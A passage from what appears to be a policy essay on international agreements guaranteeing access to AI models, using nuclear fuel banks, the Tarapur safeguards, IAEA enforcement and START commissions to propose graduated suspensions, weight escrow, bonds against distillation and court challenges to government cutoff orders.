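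Uranium suits a fuel bank because a country can store it for years, and fuel from 2019 runs a reactor as well as fuel from 2026. Nobody can store a model's future answers, so an AI bank would have to hold chips and a recent copy of the weights, and replace the copy every few months. It would also cost far more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that leaving a 100-megawatt data centre idle for one month would forgo more revenue than the fuel bank's whole budget for 20 years. A shared AI reserve would be affordable only if it sold its capacity to customers who had agreed to give it up in an emergency.

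### Developers against their own government

A developer that loses sales because of a government order shares its foreign customers' interest in getting the order lifted. Anthropic's efforts in June probably did more to bring Fable 5 back than any foreign government's protest.

Anthropic's continued withholding of Mythos 5 showed the limits of the alliance. A developer needs licences, public contracts and goodwill at home, and its staff could face prosecution for defying an order. It cannot easily avoid these pressures by moving the weights to a foreign subsidiary, because American export rules can still apply to a technology abroad.

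An agreement can still require the developer to use every lawful means it has. It could require the developer to apply for a licence within a day, send the recipient whatever parts of the order it may disclose, and challenge the order in court if independent lawyers consider it unlawful. It should also require the developer to help customers move their data and software to the fallback. The court challenge matters most, because a developer is much better placed than a foreign hospital to bring a case in the developer's home country.

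A recipient can also have allies inside the government. In 1980 the Carter administration argued for supplying India with nuclear fuel, against its own regulator and sceptics in Congress. A recipient that deals with only one department has nobody else in government to turn to if that department orders the cutoff.

### When the recipient breaks its safeguards

A provider needs less help with enforcement because it can stop providing access. The danger is that it will cut off too much access over a minor breach. The 1971 safeguards agreement for Tarapur set out steps for responding to a breach. The IAEA's board would first tell the government at fault to correct the breach at once. The agency could take further measures only if the government failed to do so within a reasonable time. The board could also make its decisions take effect immediately, while any dispute about them continued.

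An AI agreement could first suspend the account at fault, then the organisation responsible, and the whole country only if its government refused to act. An ongoing theft of weights would justify skipping steps. The panel that reviews the provider's suspensions should also judge these cases, because each side tends to describe its own breach as a response to the other's. Until the panel decides, the escrow holders should keep any copy of the weights locked.

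The effects of some breaches last longer than the provider's leverage. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur*, a brief written for the American side, accused India of breaching the 1963 agreement and urged Washington to suspend the French fuel deliveries until India gave assurances. If India refused, the United States could end the agreement and call in loans. The brief called for action before 1993, because the deliveries would end that year and Washington could no longer threaten to suspend them, while the plutonium made from the fuel would remain. Similarly, a recipient that has secretly distilled a model still has the copy after the provider closes the recipient's accounts. The recipient should therefore post a bond too, and leave it in escrow for a year or two after access ends.

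Somebody also has to be willing to act on a finding. Wasil and colleagues point out in their review of five security agreements that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot punish. It referred Iran's violations to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions that individual governments had to carry out. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could go a little further with Syria and suspend some of its membership rights. An auditor of AI access will also be limited to inspecting and reporting unless the agreement sets automatic consequences for the violations it reports.

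*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes giving an international network of AI safety institutes the authority to pause development of models with unacceptable risks, a stronger power than the IAEA has. But most such institutes belong to governments, and in September 2026 the White House kept Britain's institute from accessing a new American model with only a request.

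Past agreements also suggest what keeps parties from leaving. Wasil and colleagues find that effective agreements verify compliance and offer members a benefit, such as help with peaceful chemistry or nuclear power. After the United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018, Iran kept to its limits at first, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified. A recipient that loses access may likewise honour its safeguards for a while in the hope that supply resumes. The agreement should let it withdraw them in stages so that it still has something to offer.

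Regular meetings also help. The joint commission under the START I nuclear treaty met several times a year, could hold special sessions, and resolved the disputes that arose. When Russia suspended New START in February 2023, the successor commission had not met since October 2021. An AI agreement could treat a missed meeting as a breach in itself, which would give the recipient time to test its fallback while the service was still running.
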